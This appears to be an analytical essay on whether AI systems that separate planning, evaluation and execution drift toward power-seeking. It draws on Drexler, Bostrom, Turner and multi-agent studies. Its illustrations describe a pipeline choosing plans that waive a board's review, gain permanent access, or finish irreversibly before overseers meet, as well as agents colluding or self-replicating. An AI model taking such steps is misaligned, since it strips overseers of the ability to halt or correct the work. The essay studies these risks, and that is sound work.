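# Do plan evaluators favor power-seeking plans? Instrumental convergence in AI systems that separate planning, evaluation and execution

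## Separating planning, evaluation and execution, and the worry about power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, because those steps help with nearly any goal. Writers on AI safety usually apply the thesis to a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans. Some proposed AI systems divide this work among components, so that one produces candidate plans, others score them, and still others carry out the winner. The thesis may not apply to these systems, because a component that only writes or scores plans need not have goals about what happens afterwards.

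In a system built this way, a generator produces plans, and an evaluator, which may be a model or a person, scores them by some criterion, such as probability of success minus cost. A selection rule then picks either the best plan or any plan that scores above a threshold. Finally, an executor carries out all or part of the chosen plan.

### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler proposed a design that separates planning, evaluation and execution. He contrasted it with the older picture of advanced AI as a "unitary agent", a single system that has its own goals, forms plans that outsiders may be unable to read, and acts on them, against opposition if necessary. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt. Generative models propose many different plans, and the system discards most of them. Independent critics compare the rest, and task-specific agents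 carry out the chosen plan in steps, within schedules and budgets.

Drexler gives building a factory as one example of a job that suits this approach. The managers describe the factory they want and their budget, and several models draft plans for it. Other models check the cost estimates and look for weak points. The managers pick a draft. One agent then negotiates with suppliers while another designs the floor, each with its own deadline and budget. Separate systems check the milestones and report back so that the managers can revise the plan.

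In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) lists proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing as distinct jobs and leaves the consequential choice to humans, advised by competing AI systems. But dividing the work this way does not ensure that humans choose. One reader who commented on Drexler's 2023 essay assumed that an AI model could do the evaluating, by judging whether a plan's projected outcomes match what users prefer. Where people do choose, they choose among drafts written by models and rely on comparisons made by models.

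Another commenter calculated that picking one finished plan out of four billion supplies only 32 bits of information about what the evaluator prefers, while the plan itself may be kilobytes long. Most of the chosen plan's content therefore comes from the generator, and the evaluator's influence lies in choosing which plan gets through.

The open agency model separates roles but does not specify how capable the models filling them are. Drexler added a note to the essay clarifying that very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. In a follow-up essay, *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler suggested that a single model could help design the arrangement and then fill every role in it, since similar roles may need only different prompts. The safety of the design therefore cannot depend on the planner being too weak to think of a dangerous plan.

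Using one model throughout also fits poorly with Drexler's proposal for preventing a different problem, collusion among the components against the people they serve. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists small numbers, free communication, and shared histories and objectives among the conditions that make collusion easier, and recommends many diverse components with narrow channels between them. Copies of one model begin with a shared history, even if their prompts and information differ. But the worry about power does not depend on collusion, since it can arise even when each component does its own job honestly.

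### Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

Drexler responds briefly to the fear of power-seeking in the 2023 essay, arguing that an agent's open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power, while an agency's bounded tasks come with limits on time and money. A later overview of Drexler's position, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, explains the reasoning. A system that maximizes something without end can always use more computing power or another year of operation. An executor told to install a production line by June for a fixed sum has finished when the line runs, and it does better by using fewer resources. Drexler writes that such tasks "don't engender convergent instrumental goals".

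The same overview argues that people expect intelligence to come with an urge to survive because every animal intelligence evolved under the condition that it survive. Developers optimize AI models to perform tasks, and the training objective does not include the model's own survival. *Role Architectures* similarly argues that language models trained only to predict text have no preferences among states of the world. Drexler does not treat this as a guarantee, because such models can play characters that have goals, and their training text includes many stories in which an AI seeks world domination. A generator with no ambitions could therefore still write an ambitious plan, because its training text contains many examples.

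Drexler also accepts the classic analysis that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would favor acquiring resources and preserving themselves, and might get around constraints. The disagreement is over whether this kind of goal pursuit comes with high capability or is a design choice.

The appeal to bounded tasks faces two difficulties. First, a commenter on the 2023 essay saw no reason why a unitary agent could not have a deadline and a budget as well. If that is right, the protection comes from the limits, and separating the roles adds little on this point, though it may still make plans easier to inspect. Second, Drexler himself notes in *Role Architectures* that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task. A model might spend a minute writing a plan under which the system buys land for ten years, so bounding the generator's task does not bound the plan. The limits help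 only if they apply to the plan and to everything the executors do under it.

Another commenter argued that even if every component were mostly aligned with human wishes, the system would be under "immense optimization pressure" to obtain a larger budget. The reply in the same discussion was that deception leaves a record in the logs, and people stop using a model they have caught deceiving them. That is a fair answer to the risk of deception, but a plan could also openly ask for twice the money and give sound reasons. How well budgets and deadlines work as safeguards therefore depends on how the evaluator treats such requests, which is discussed later under criteria that limit resources.

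### Instrumental convergence

The thesis entered the AI literature through the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, argues that AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully unless their designers took great care. It describes drives to self-improve, protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

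In a talk the following month, available in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro illustrated the idea with a robot that cares only about playing chess, though his reasoning uses nothing specific to chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it places very low value on actions that allow this and will act to prevent it. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost all goals, including chess, so the robot has reason to acquire more. If modifying its own code would serve its goal, it will treat any barrier its designers put in the way as a problem to solve.

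The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across many final goals and situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. His categories are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

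Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Filing tax returns is useful for many human purposes, but people don't normally speak of a drive to file taxes. His version of instrumental convergence is a claim about which steps are useful, and a step can be useful in a plan whoever or whatever wrote it. The claim can therefore apply to a pipeline even if none of its parts has urges.

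Sorting such steps into three kinds makes plans easier to analyze. Some steps acquire resources, such as money, computing power, land, staff or information. Others preserve options, for instance by holding a second site in reserve or keeping a system running after its task could have ended. The third kind removes obstacles, which may be technical faults, competitors, or people with the authority to halt the work. A step of any of these kinds is a convergent instrumental step if it is useful for many different goals. Most convergent instrumental steps are ordinary good management. A factory plan, for example, should include funding and a spare supplier. The worry is about how far such steps go and at whose expense.

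Bostrom attached conditions to the thesis. An agent may not benefit from acquiring resources if getting them, or turning them into something useful, takes too much effort. Rivals with similar powers also complicate the reasoning, in ways that Bostrom thought nobody yet fully understood. A modest goal does not necessarily stop an agent from acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but if testing uses up nothing the agent cares about and no other action has higher expected value, the agent will keep testing and acquiring resources for the tests.

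In the paperclip case, the system can pursue a bounded goal without limit because it can always become slightly more certain that it has met the goal. This behavior depends on further effort having no relevant downside. Drexler's tasks have a budget and a deadline, so further effort does have a downside, and his claim is compatible with the paperclip case. It is still unclear whether the downsides in a real task are large enough to outweigh the gains from further resources, and whether the evaluator takes them into account.

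### Power, and plans that yield it

Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, legal authority, computing capacity and control over infrastructure are all forms of it. Alexander Turner and co-authors later formalized this informal notion as POWER, a mathematical quantity that the theorems about scoring criteria rely on.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) bases a detailed case for concern on the hypothesis that suitably intelligent and strategic agents, engaged in suitable kinds of planning, will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and maintain power. The systems in Carlsmith's argument both make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world that represent the effects of gaining power over people with reasonable accuracy. Carlsmith contrasts this danger with a nuclear accident, where contamination is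 hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would be trying to, and would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

A pipeline fits neither description well. If interference is a foreseeable reason for failure, a plan that is likely to succeed may include measures against it, and the executors will carry out those measures along with the rest of the plan. People who then try to halt the work will meet organized resistance, even though there may be no component that wants to keep control.

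Choosing a plan that yields power is therefore different from wanting power. A firm that takes the lowest-interest loan may end up with a much larger credit line than it needed, even though it only wanted low interest. Similarly, an evaluator that scores plans only by their chance of success may pick one that happens to leave the system in control of a regional electricity supply. Here, a power-seeking plan is one that leaves the system with more power than the alternatives would, whatever any component intended. Plans can be power-seeking to different degrees. Even a plan to rent a slightly larger warehouse than the other plans call for meets the definition, so the label does not by itself show that a plan is dangerous.

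### The argument in premises

The essay *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, which considers agents assembled from separable parts, includes among its open questions how instrumental convergence extends to such systems. One of its authors wrote about a year later that they had not got much further toward good answers. An argument that it does extend can be put as follows:

1. For many different goals, plans that acquire resources, preserve options or remove obstacles have a higher chance of success than plans that do not.
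2. Evaluators reward a plan's chance of success.
3. The system executes the plan that scores best.
4. Therefore the system as a whole may seek power, even though none of its parts does.

The premises are about what works in the world (premise 1), the criterion (premise 2) and the selection rule (premise 3), and none of them refers to a motive. The conclusion is qualified with "may", and a stronger version would have to address several problems. A step that raises the chance of success can still lower the score if the criterion also penalizes the step's downsides. A power-seeking plan can't be selected unless the generator proposes it. Premise 3 is weaker if the selection rule accepts any adequate plan, or if a manager rejects the top-scoring one.

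The next section follows one plan through a pipeline to show how premises 1 to 3 could together produce the conclusion. Two sections then cover premise 1, one on which plans tend to succeed at a given goal and one on theorems that cover many criteria at once. The section on the criteria people actually use tests whether those theorems carry over to premise 2, and the experiments test premises 1 and 2 on real models. The last two sections before the conclusion examine possible ways to make the argument fail. The first covers limits and penalties on resources, influence and unusual plans, which bear on premises 2 and 3. The second covers criteria that judge a plan's steps as well as its results, which bear on premise 2.

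## How a resource-gathering plan can win when no component seeks power

A constructed example shows how premises 1 to 3 can combine. Its numbers are hypothetical and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose the managers of a hospital group want a pipeline to move their patient records to a new database by the end of the year. Finishing on time is worth 100 units to them. The evaluator multiplies each plan's chance of success by 100 and subtracts the plan's cost, and the selection rule picks the plan with the highest score. The generator offers three plans.

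| Plan | Chance of success | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: use the granted budget | 0.80 | 10 | 70 |
| Plan 2: first secure spare computing, supplier contracts and standing access | 0.92 | 15 | 77 |
| Plan 3: as Plan 2, and also get the mid-project review waived | 0.96 | 15 | 81 |

Standing access means permanent permission to enter the hospitals' computer systems, so the executors don't have to apply each time. At the mid-project review, a board could pause or end the work.

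Plan 3 gets the highest score. Its spare computing, contracts and access make it cost 5 units more than Plan 1, but they raise the chance of success by 12 percentage points, which is worth 12 units. Waiving the review adds another 4 points because the board might have delayed the work past the deadline, and it costs nothing extra. The criterion counts every halt as a failure, even if the board would have been right to stop the work because the new database was leaking records. The score omits the benefit to the hospitals of being able to stop a bad project.

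No component needs a motive to produce this result. The generator answered a request for plans, the evaluator made honest estimates, and the selection rule compared three numbers. The generator doesn't have to favor plans like Plan 3. If only 2% of its drafts waive the review, and each draft is independent of the others, a batch of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one that does. Drexler's design calls for many diverse drafts, which gives the managers more to choose from but also makes it more likely that at least one such draft reaches the evaluator.

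### What the ranking depends on

The calculation isn't specific to hospitals, and the same three approaches could serve quite different tasks. The table below gives hypothetical success rates for three such tasks, with the resulting scores in brackets. The costs and the value of success stay the same.

| Task | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dredging a harbor channel | 0.75 (65) | 0.88 (73) | 0.93 (78) |
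| Translating a court archive | 0.84 (74) | 0.93 (78) | 0.95 (80) |
| Reprinting a catalog | 0.95 (85) | 0.96 (81) | 0.97 (82) |

The ranking for the harbor and the archive is the same as for the hospital records. Plan 1 wins for the catalog because the job nearly always succeeds without the extra resources. At these prices, the extra resources are worth acquiring only if they raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

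The value of the task matters too, since Plan 1 would also win in the hospital records case if moving the records were worth less than about 31 units instead of 100. The tendency is therefore strongest for tasks that are both difficult and valuable, which are also the tasks people would want a pipeline for. The next section examines whether extra resources help as much in real tasks of that sort as they do in these invented ones.

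The managers could also deduct points for what the plans acquire. Plan 1 wins again if the penalty is above 7 for Plan 2 and above 11 for Plan 3. Deducting 9 from each would put Plan 2 below Plan 1 but leave Plan 3 on top with 72, so a penalty for resources that ignores the lost review may not change the winner. A later section covers how such penalties work in practice.

Errors in the estimates can also change the ranking. If Plan 1's true chance of success were above 0.91, it would be the best of the three, and an evaluator that put it at 0.80 would wrongly choose Plan 3. An evaluator that consistently underrates modest plans could therefore favor plans that gain power even when the power brings no real advantage.

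### Adding more evaluators

Drexler's open agency has several independent critics, so at least one might object to waiving the review. The effect of an objection depends on how the selection rule combines the critics' scores. Suppose the hospital group uses three evaluators, one each for feasibility, finance and oversight.

| Evaluator | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 70 | 77 | 81 |
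| Finance | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Oversight | 76 | 73 | 70 |
| Average | 72 | 75 | 77 |

Plan 3 has the highest average even though the oversight evaluator ranks it last. That evaluator would have to score Plan 3 below 64 for Plan 2 to win instead.

If the oversight evaluator can instead veto any plan that waives the review, Plan 3 is eliminated however highly the other evaluators score it. Plan 2 then wins by 75 to 72, and the system still ends up with spare computing capacity, supplier contracts and standing access. The veto blocks only the one step that someone thought to forbid, and few people would think to forbid the steps in Plan 2, because each looks like prudent management.

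Both arrangements assume that the evaluators judge independently, but language models often don't when they can see each other's answers. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) studies cases in which a model abandons a correct answer because other models assert a wrong one. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to agree with people, but the paper argues that this is incomplete and that better training alone will not fix the problem. An oversight evaluator that reads two favorable verdicts before giving its own might therefore raise its score for Plan 3 or fail to use its veto. Collecting the scores separately would remove that pressure, though evaluators built on the same model could still miss the same problems.

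Authority also seems to matter more than the number of reviewers. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one manager agent and eight coding agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had one target for catching cases and another for keeping costs down, and could not meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent.

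In separate runs, the researchers gave each coder a reviewer, had the coders review one another, or had the manager review everything. They also repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems, but no version reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and give one agent the authority to change any part of the program to meet it.

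These agents reviewed code rather than choosing among plans, so the result is only indirect evidence about evaluator panels. Still, it suggests that an oversight evaluator needs to see the whole plan and have the power to act on it, and that adding another vote may achieve little.

### Carrying out the plan in pieces

Once Plan 3 wins, the system divides it into jobs. One executor rents servers. Another negotiates three-year contracts with the firms that convert old records. A third applies for standing access to patient records, and a fourth writes to the board explaining why a review would endanger the deadline. Each job is lawful and finite, and on its own would look like ordinary project administration. Together, the jobs leave the system with permanent access to every patient record, contracts that bind its suppliers, and no scheduled review at which the board could stop the work.

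In his more recent essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, Drexler says that executors should work "within scopes bounded in authority and resources, not capability". All four executors in the example meet this condition. But limits on each job restrain the total only if someone adds up what all the jobs acquire, and no executor has that task.

An executor might refuse its part if it saw where the plan led, but experiments on teams of language models suggest that dividing the work makes this less likely. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting proposals and two were software projects, including an earlier version of the sepsis task. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1,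 teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting proposals, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded every case in which an agent had refused the work.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent split the task into narrow parts, and ethical limits that it had not written into a part tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents with jobs such as web searches or financial projections contributed without objecting. Second, agents busy with their own jobs ignored emails that raised ethical problems, and then stopped including the objectors in later messages. In the hospital example, an executor that questioned the waiver could lose its influence in the same way, without anyone deciding to overrule it.

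Srinivasan and colleagues later measured part of this effect in the sepsis task. They recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. They call this diffusion of responsibility because agents that would have dealt with a problem when working alone left it alone when it was outside their assigned job. The explanation worked less well in a second task, which was to build a news recommender.

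*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports a related failure in six leading models. When a main model splits up a task and delegates the parts to other models, the safety training of the individual models does not carry over to the system as a whole. This happens even when no attacker has deliberately split up a harmful request.

The size of the gap varies widely across models and tasks. Shen and colleagues found that it nearly vanished on the consulting and sepsis tasks when they switched to the newer Claude Opus 4.5, but did not shrink on the news recommender. They found little or no gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose single agents already had low ethics scores. More capable models don't reliably remove the gap. Of the five models Srinivasan and colleagues tested, Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender.

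None of this work measured whether the teams gained resources or control. It supports one step of the hospital example, which is that a concern about the whole task can disappear when a system divides the task into parts.

System-level behavior can also arise through repeated interaction. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes market simulations in which language-model agents divided up products among themselves or reduced competition, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, and an auditor who examined any single agent could have missed the collusion. The executors of Plan 3 don't need to interact, because the plan already coordinates them.

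### Testing whether the whole system seeks power

Choosing Plan 3 once does not show that the system seeks power, since the plan may have won because of some peculiarity of the task. In *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed a better test, which is to look at what a system brings about and ignore what goes on inside it. A system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it produces that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

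This suggests asking whether, across many unrelated tasks, a pipeline chooses plans that yield more power, and whether it chooses another route to power if someone closes one.

The invented tasks above give mixed results on the first question, since Plan 3 wins for the records, the harbor and the archive but loses for the catalog. To explore the second, suppose the managers forbid waivers and run the pipeline again. One of the new drafts keeps the review but moves all the records and deletes the old database a week before the board meets. It has a 0.95 chance of success and costs 15, so it scores 80 and beats Plan 2. The board still meets, but too late to prevent the move or the deletion. If the pipeline kept finding substitutes like this, it would be power-seeking in Soares's sense, even though the generator only drafts and the evaluator only scores.

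For a third comparison, suppose a draft adds the purchase of unrelated land to Plan 2, at a cost of 2 and with no effect on the chance of success. It scores 75 and loses to Plan 2. A system that valued power for its own sake would buy the land, but this pipeline gathers power only as far as doing so raises the score. The managers can therefore change what it gathers by changing the criterion, and nothing in the evaluator would resist the change. However, they may have less opportunity to do so after the system has carried out a plan that removes their chance to intervene.

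Commenters on Soares's essay doubted that wanting in the behaviorist sense is the kind that makes AI dangerous. One argued that if a system finds good strategies for whatever its prompt requests, people can control what it wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people lacking that control. This objection is strong when the worry is the task itself. It is weaker here, because the managers can change the task from hospital records to a harbor channel and still get a plan that secures standing access and avoids review. These power-gathering steps result from the criterion and from their usefulness in many tasks, rather than from the particular task in the prompt.

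Another commenter pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans to win but does nothing if someone flips over the board. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it has no representation of that threat. Similarly, a pipeline can favor plans that avoid the review only if the generator can describe such a plan and the evaluator's estimates include the risk that the review will stop the work. If the estimates left out the risk of interference, plans that skip the review would gain no advantage from doing so. But the estimates would also be wrong for most large projects, so the pipeline's owners would have reason to improve them.

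A third commenter observed that the answer depends on which parts are counted as the system. A language model with no goals may show nothing that looks like wanting, even if the model and the software that repeatedly calls it show a good deal of it when taken together. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason for this. A language model predicts text, and the software around it turns the predictions into actions, so part of what controls the system's behavior lies outside the model. A test of a pipeline therefore has to cover the generator, evaluator, selection rule and executors together, because testing the generator alone would show only that it sometimes drafts ambitious plans.

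### Whether people can reject such plans

Drexler would answer that people can read a plan like Plan 3 and reject it. *The Resource Frame* describes plans as "information artifacts, not commitments", and no plan is carried out until someone chooses it. In the 2023 essay on open agencies, Drexler adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

*The Resource Frame* also argues that Bostrom's thesis holds only for systems that act on final goals rather than merely reason about them. Plan 3 wins even though no component meets that condition. Drexler allows that some ways of deploying AI might lead to convergent behavior. The same essay warns of harm from systems that successfully optimize measures people chose, a warning that fits Plan 3 well.

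A system whose managers can read and reject plans has a real advantage over one that plans in secret. In the example, the waiver is a line in a document, and a careful manager could strike it out. But the criterion gives the manager a reason to leave it in. Plan 3's author can say exactly why the review endangers the deadline, and the evaluators' scores support the argument. A manager who rejects Plan 3 gives up 4 points by choosing Plan 2, or 11 by choosing Plan 1, for a benefit that the scores don't show.

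Soares had a more basic objection to dividing AI into parts. In a 2022 review of alignment proposals, he criticized Drexler's proposal to split AI into separate services, which predates the essay on open agencies. He argued against an imagined version of Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler's views. Soares expected that either the services would lack the heart of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself.

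*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by the researcher known as davidad, proposes a related design that keeps planning separate from acting, and also from modeling the world and learning what people want. Answering this objection in the discussion below the post, davidad agreed that one part would hold the dangerous intelligence, and said that it would be the planner. Formal specifications would give the planner the right objective, and a program would check mathematically that the plans met those specifications. davidad accepted that this sidesteps the problem of building an AI to which humanity could happily defer forever, and presented the design as a stopgap. Another participant replied that the objection confuses Drexler's services model with his argument about collusion, which does not assume any limit on intelligence.

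The hospital example doesn't depend on either of the results that Soares expected. The generator need not be dangerously intelligent, because an experienced procurement officer could write Plan 3, and the plan still gives the system more power than the managers intended. Soares's objection matters more as generators improve, because a very capable planner could write plans whose effects on power no evaluator recognizes. One participant in the discussion of davidad's post argued similarly that anything able to find a plan that passes a formal check also puts adversarial pressure on that check.

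davidad's reply makes safety depend on what the specification includes. Suppose it required only that the records arrive by the end of the year with a probability of at least 0.9. The checker would reject Plan 1, which has a 0.80 chance of success, and approve Plans 2 and 3. davidad intended the specification to contain limits on harm as well as a target, but a limit would exclude Plan 3 only if it covered the loss of the board's power to stop the work.

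## Which candidate plans tend to succeed

In the hospital example, Plans 2 and 3 beat Plan 1 because their invented chances of success were higher. According to Premise 1, plans like these really do succeed more often, and for many different goals. Some writers on AI risk go much further and hold that nearly every plan capable of achieving a very hard goal is dangerous, whoever or whatever wrote it. If they are right, almost any working plan that a generator supplies for such a goal will be dangerous.

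### Danger in the plan itself

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, gave this view its best-known form in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in some formal language, with the draw weighted by length. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve an extremely ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a simulation of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger claims that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. The claim does not depend on an author with goals or self-awareness, because a plan here is only a sequence of actions.

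He gives three reasons. First, the task is so hard that success usually requires knowledge and technology that could do a lot of other damage. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates threats. Third, human bodies and the food, water and air people need are resources, and people are potential threats because they might build a rival AI.

Only the point about gathering resources and eliminating threats matches premise 1. The point about technology shows that a successful plan creates dangerous means, which is different from using them. The point about human bodies is needed to get from power to extinction, and a plan can gather power without going nearly that far, as Plan 3 does. Bensinger thinks the vast majority of successful plans are dangerous. He allows for exceptions and offers no count or proof.

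If the weighting by length favors short plans, as commenters on the essay assumed, few of the plans will be long enough to include all the engineering that whole-brain emulation requires. Many of the short plans that work would probably leave the engineering to something else, for instance by building a powerful AI and following its instructions. Such plans may well be deadly, but we can infer little from them about the kind of long, detailed plan that Drexler's factory managers would read.

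Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his pessimism about advanced AI, had made a similar argument in 2021, in a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo that Soares moderated. Yudkowsky suggested imagining, instead of an AI that wants paperclips, a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The time machine has no mind, but it will emit instructions for building tiny machines that kill the programmers if those would lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky's point was that whether killing the programmers leads to more paperclips is a fact about the world, not about whatever produces the plan.

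Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans down for people to read, as a generator does. Yudkowsky asked in response what criterion selects the plans that people see. He saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype a dangerous DNA sequence designed by an AI into an email to the laboratory. He granted that a planner built to consider only hypothetical situations might be somewhat less dangerous, but said it would become dangerous, with no internal change, once someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical.

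Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more optimistic in a later conversation. He agreed that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences and that this reasoning is a major source of danger. But he thought that if planning were separated from execution, an AI would have to be more intelligent before the danger became fatal, because its plan would have to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out did not realize where it led. He also thought that the reasoning is dangerous only if it aims at a bad goal. Yudkowsky thought the separation would not make AI significantly safer if the plans were powerful enough to save the world when humans carried them out.

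Shah's argument offers less protection against a plan like the hospital group's Plan 3, which managers can understand and still prefer.

### A dangerous answer from a model that wants nothing

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) describes a hypothetical language model that predicts text extremely well but has no wants or memory and can't manage more than about ten seconds of human-equivalent thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back.

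The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac writes that, if run, the program might have crashed or ordered a great many paperclips. Alternatively, some of the copies of the model that it called might have detected that they were badly coordinated and written code to fix this. In the worst case, a network of programs would have spread across the available computers, kept shared records and shut down its less organized branches.

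The original model only has to identify a tool that would probably work, and no part of it aims at this result. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from skill at finding what works, and that agents appear in the story because building one is an effective way to get things done. Blocking one route may therefore achieve little. If the user forbids the model to call itself, its plan calls a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice may lead to self-replicating machines that someone could turn into a weapon.

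The story is an illustration and gives no evidence that a model with those limits could produce such a network. Its most speculative events also happen only after someone runs the program, which the user easily declines to do. In a pipeline, the evaluator and the selection rule would make that decision. An evaluator that scored answers by the expected number of paperclips would rank the program above the online shops whenever it predicted the program would work, but one that penalized code with no clear limit on what the code might do would rank the shops higher.

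### What selection adds

Alexander Turner generalizes this point in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (Turner, 2026). He argues that facts about the world or about the set of possible plans can't by themselves determine which plan an AI picks.

Turner distinguishes instrumental convergence from what he calls success-conditioned convergence, Bensinger's claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behavior. Because this claim is about plans, it could be true of a system with a single fixed goal, whereas the theorems in the next section are based on counting goals.

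Turner illustrates what the world does determine with a hallway that has apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. Someone with only a few minutes can't eat both, whatever they want and however they think. The world rules out some outcomes and forces a trade-off among the rest, but the person still decides which door to go through.

Safety can involve the same kind of trade-off. Suppose one system always picks the plan *p* with the highest chance of success:

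choice = argmax over *p* in Plans of SuccessProbability(*p*)

Another system does the same after discarding every dangerous plan. If it identifies danger correctly, it will never choose a dangerous plan, but it will succeed less often. The difference in the chance of success is the alignment tax. In Turner's account, the size of the tax depends on the world, and whether a system incurs it depends on how the system chooses plans.

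The hospital example has a tax of this kind. Keeping the review lowers the managers' chance of success by 4 percentage points, and settling for Plan 1 lowers it by 16. For the catalog, settling for Plan 1 lowers the chance of success by only 2 points.

Turner also argues that some tasks, such as torturing everyone forever, have no safe way to succeed, so attempting them is dangerous whatever the system is like. At the other extreme, when safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the system chooses among plans. Most tasks fall between these extremes, and the outcome depends on both the task and how the system chooses.

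Turner uses "AI psychology" for anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. One commenter worried that the phrase suggests a human-like mind, and another thought it really meant a probability distribution over possible behaviors. In a pipeline, the term covers the generator's tendencies, the criterion and the selection rule, none of which needs to resemble a mind.

Turner's objection defeats any argument that goes straight from premise 1 to the conclusion that the system may seek power. But the full argument also includes premises 2 and 3, which describe a selection process close to that of Turner's system that always picks the plan most likely to succeed. Turner does not rule out the conjecture that optimizing hard for success leads by default to dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are unsafe. Bensinger writes that safety requires machinery that draws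 from a much narrower set of plans, which concedes that the method of drawing matters.

### Counting possibilities as an explanation

A commenter on Turner's post argued that a count of possibilities might still be a good first explanation. If two containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, devices could track the particles and move the door to let them through in only one direction, but nobody needs to mention this to explain an ordinary failure. Similarly, if most programs that would produce a device for uploading minds would also kill everyone, that might be enough to explain why a particular AI's attempt ends in disaster.

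Turner replied that it would still be wrong to blame the set of programs rather than the way people generate a distribution over them. He added that how much this process explains depends on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter agreed that the distribution matters but thought people could reasonably leave an ordinary one unstated, as they do for the gas. The commenter also said the discussion had not settled whether AI resembles the gas.

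The explanation works for gas because almost all arrangements of the particles split them nearly evenly between the two sides. With only 100 particles, a given side would hold more than 55 of them about 14% of the time. With 10,000 particles, the chance of finding more than 55% on that side is below one in 10²², and real containers hold vastly more. The explanation also depends on the person closing the door having no information about where the particles are. Nobody has established anything comparable for plans. Nobody has counted the dangerous ones, and developers deliberately train generators to favor some kinds of plan over others.

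### The share of successful plans that seek power

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information, makes the disagreement more exact. Let *g* be the share of the generator's plans that seek power, *s* the chance that one of these succeeds, and *t* the chance that any other plan succeeds. The share of successful plans that seek power is then:

*gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*t*)

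The table applies the formula to three hypothetical cases.

| Case | Candidates that seek power (*g*) | Their chance of success (*s*) | Chance of success for the rest (*t*) | Share of successful plans that seek power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard task | 5% | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| Very hard task | 5% | 30% | 0.1% | 94% |
| Very hard task, with a generator that rarely proposes such plans | 0.1% | 30% | 0.1% | 23% |

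In the first case, 50 of every 1,000 candidates seek power and 30 of them succeed. Of the other 950, 95 succeed. Power-seeking plans are six times as likely to succeed as the others, but they make up only 30 of the 125 successes. On the very hard task they are 300 times as likely to succeed, because the other plans almost always fail.

This advantage determines how common power-seeking plans must be among the candidates to make up most of the successes. They must be more than one in seven candidates on the moderately hard task, but only more than one in 301 on the very hard task.

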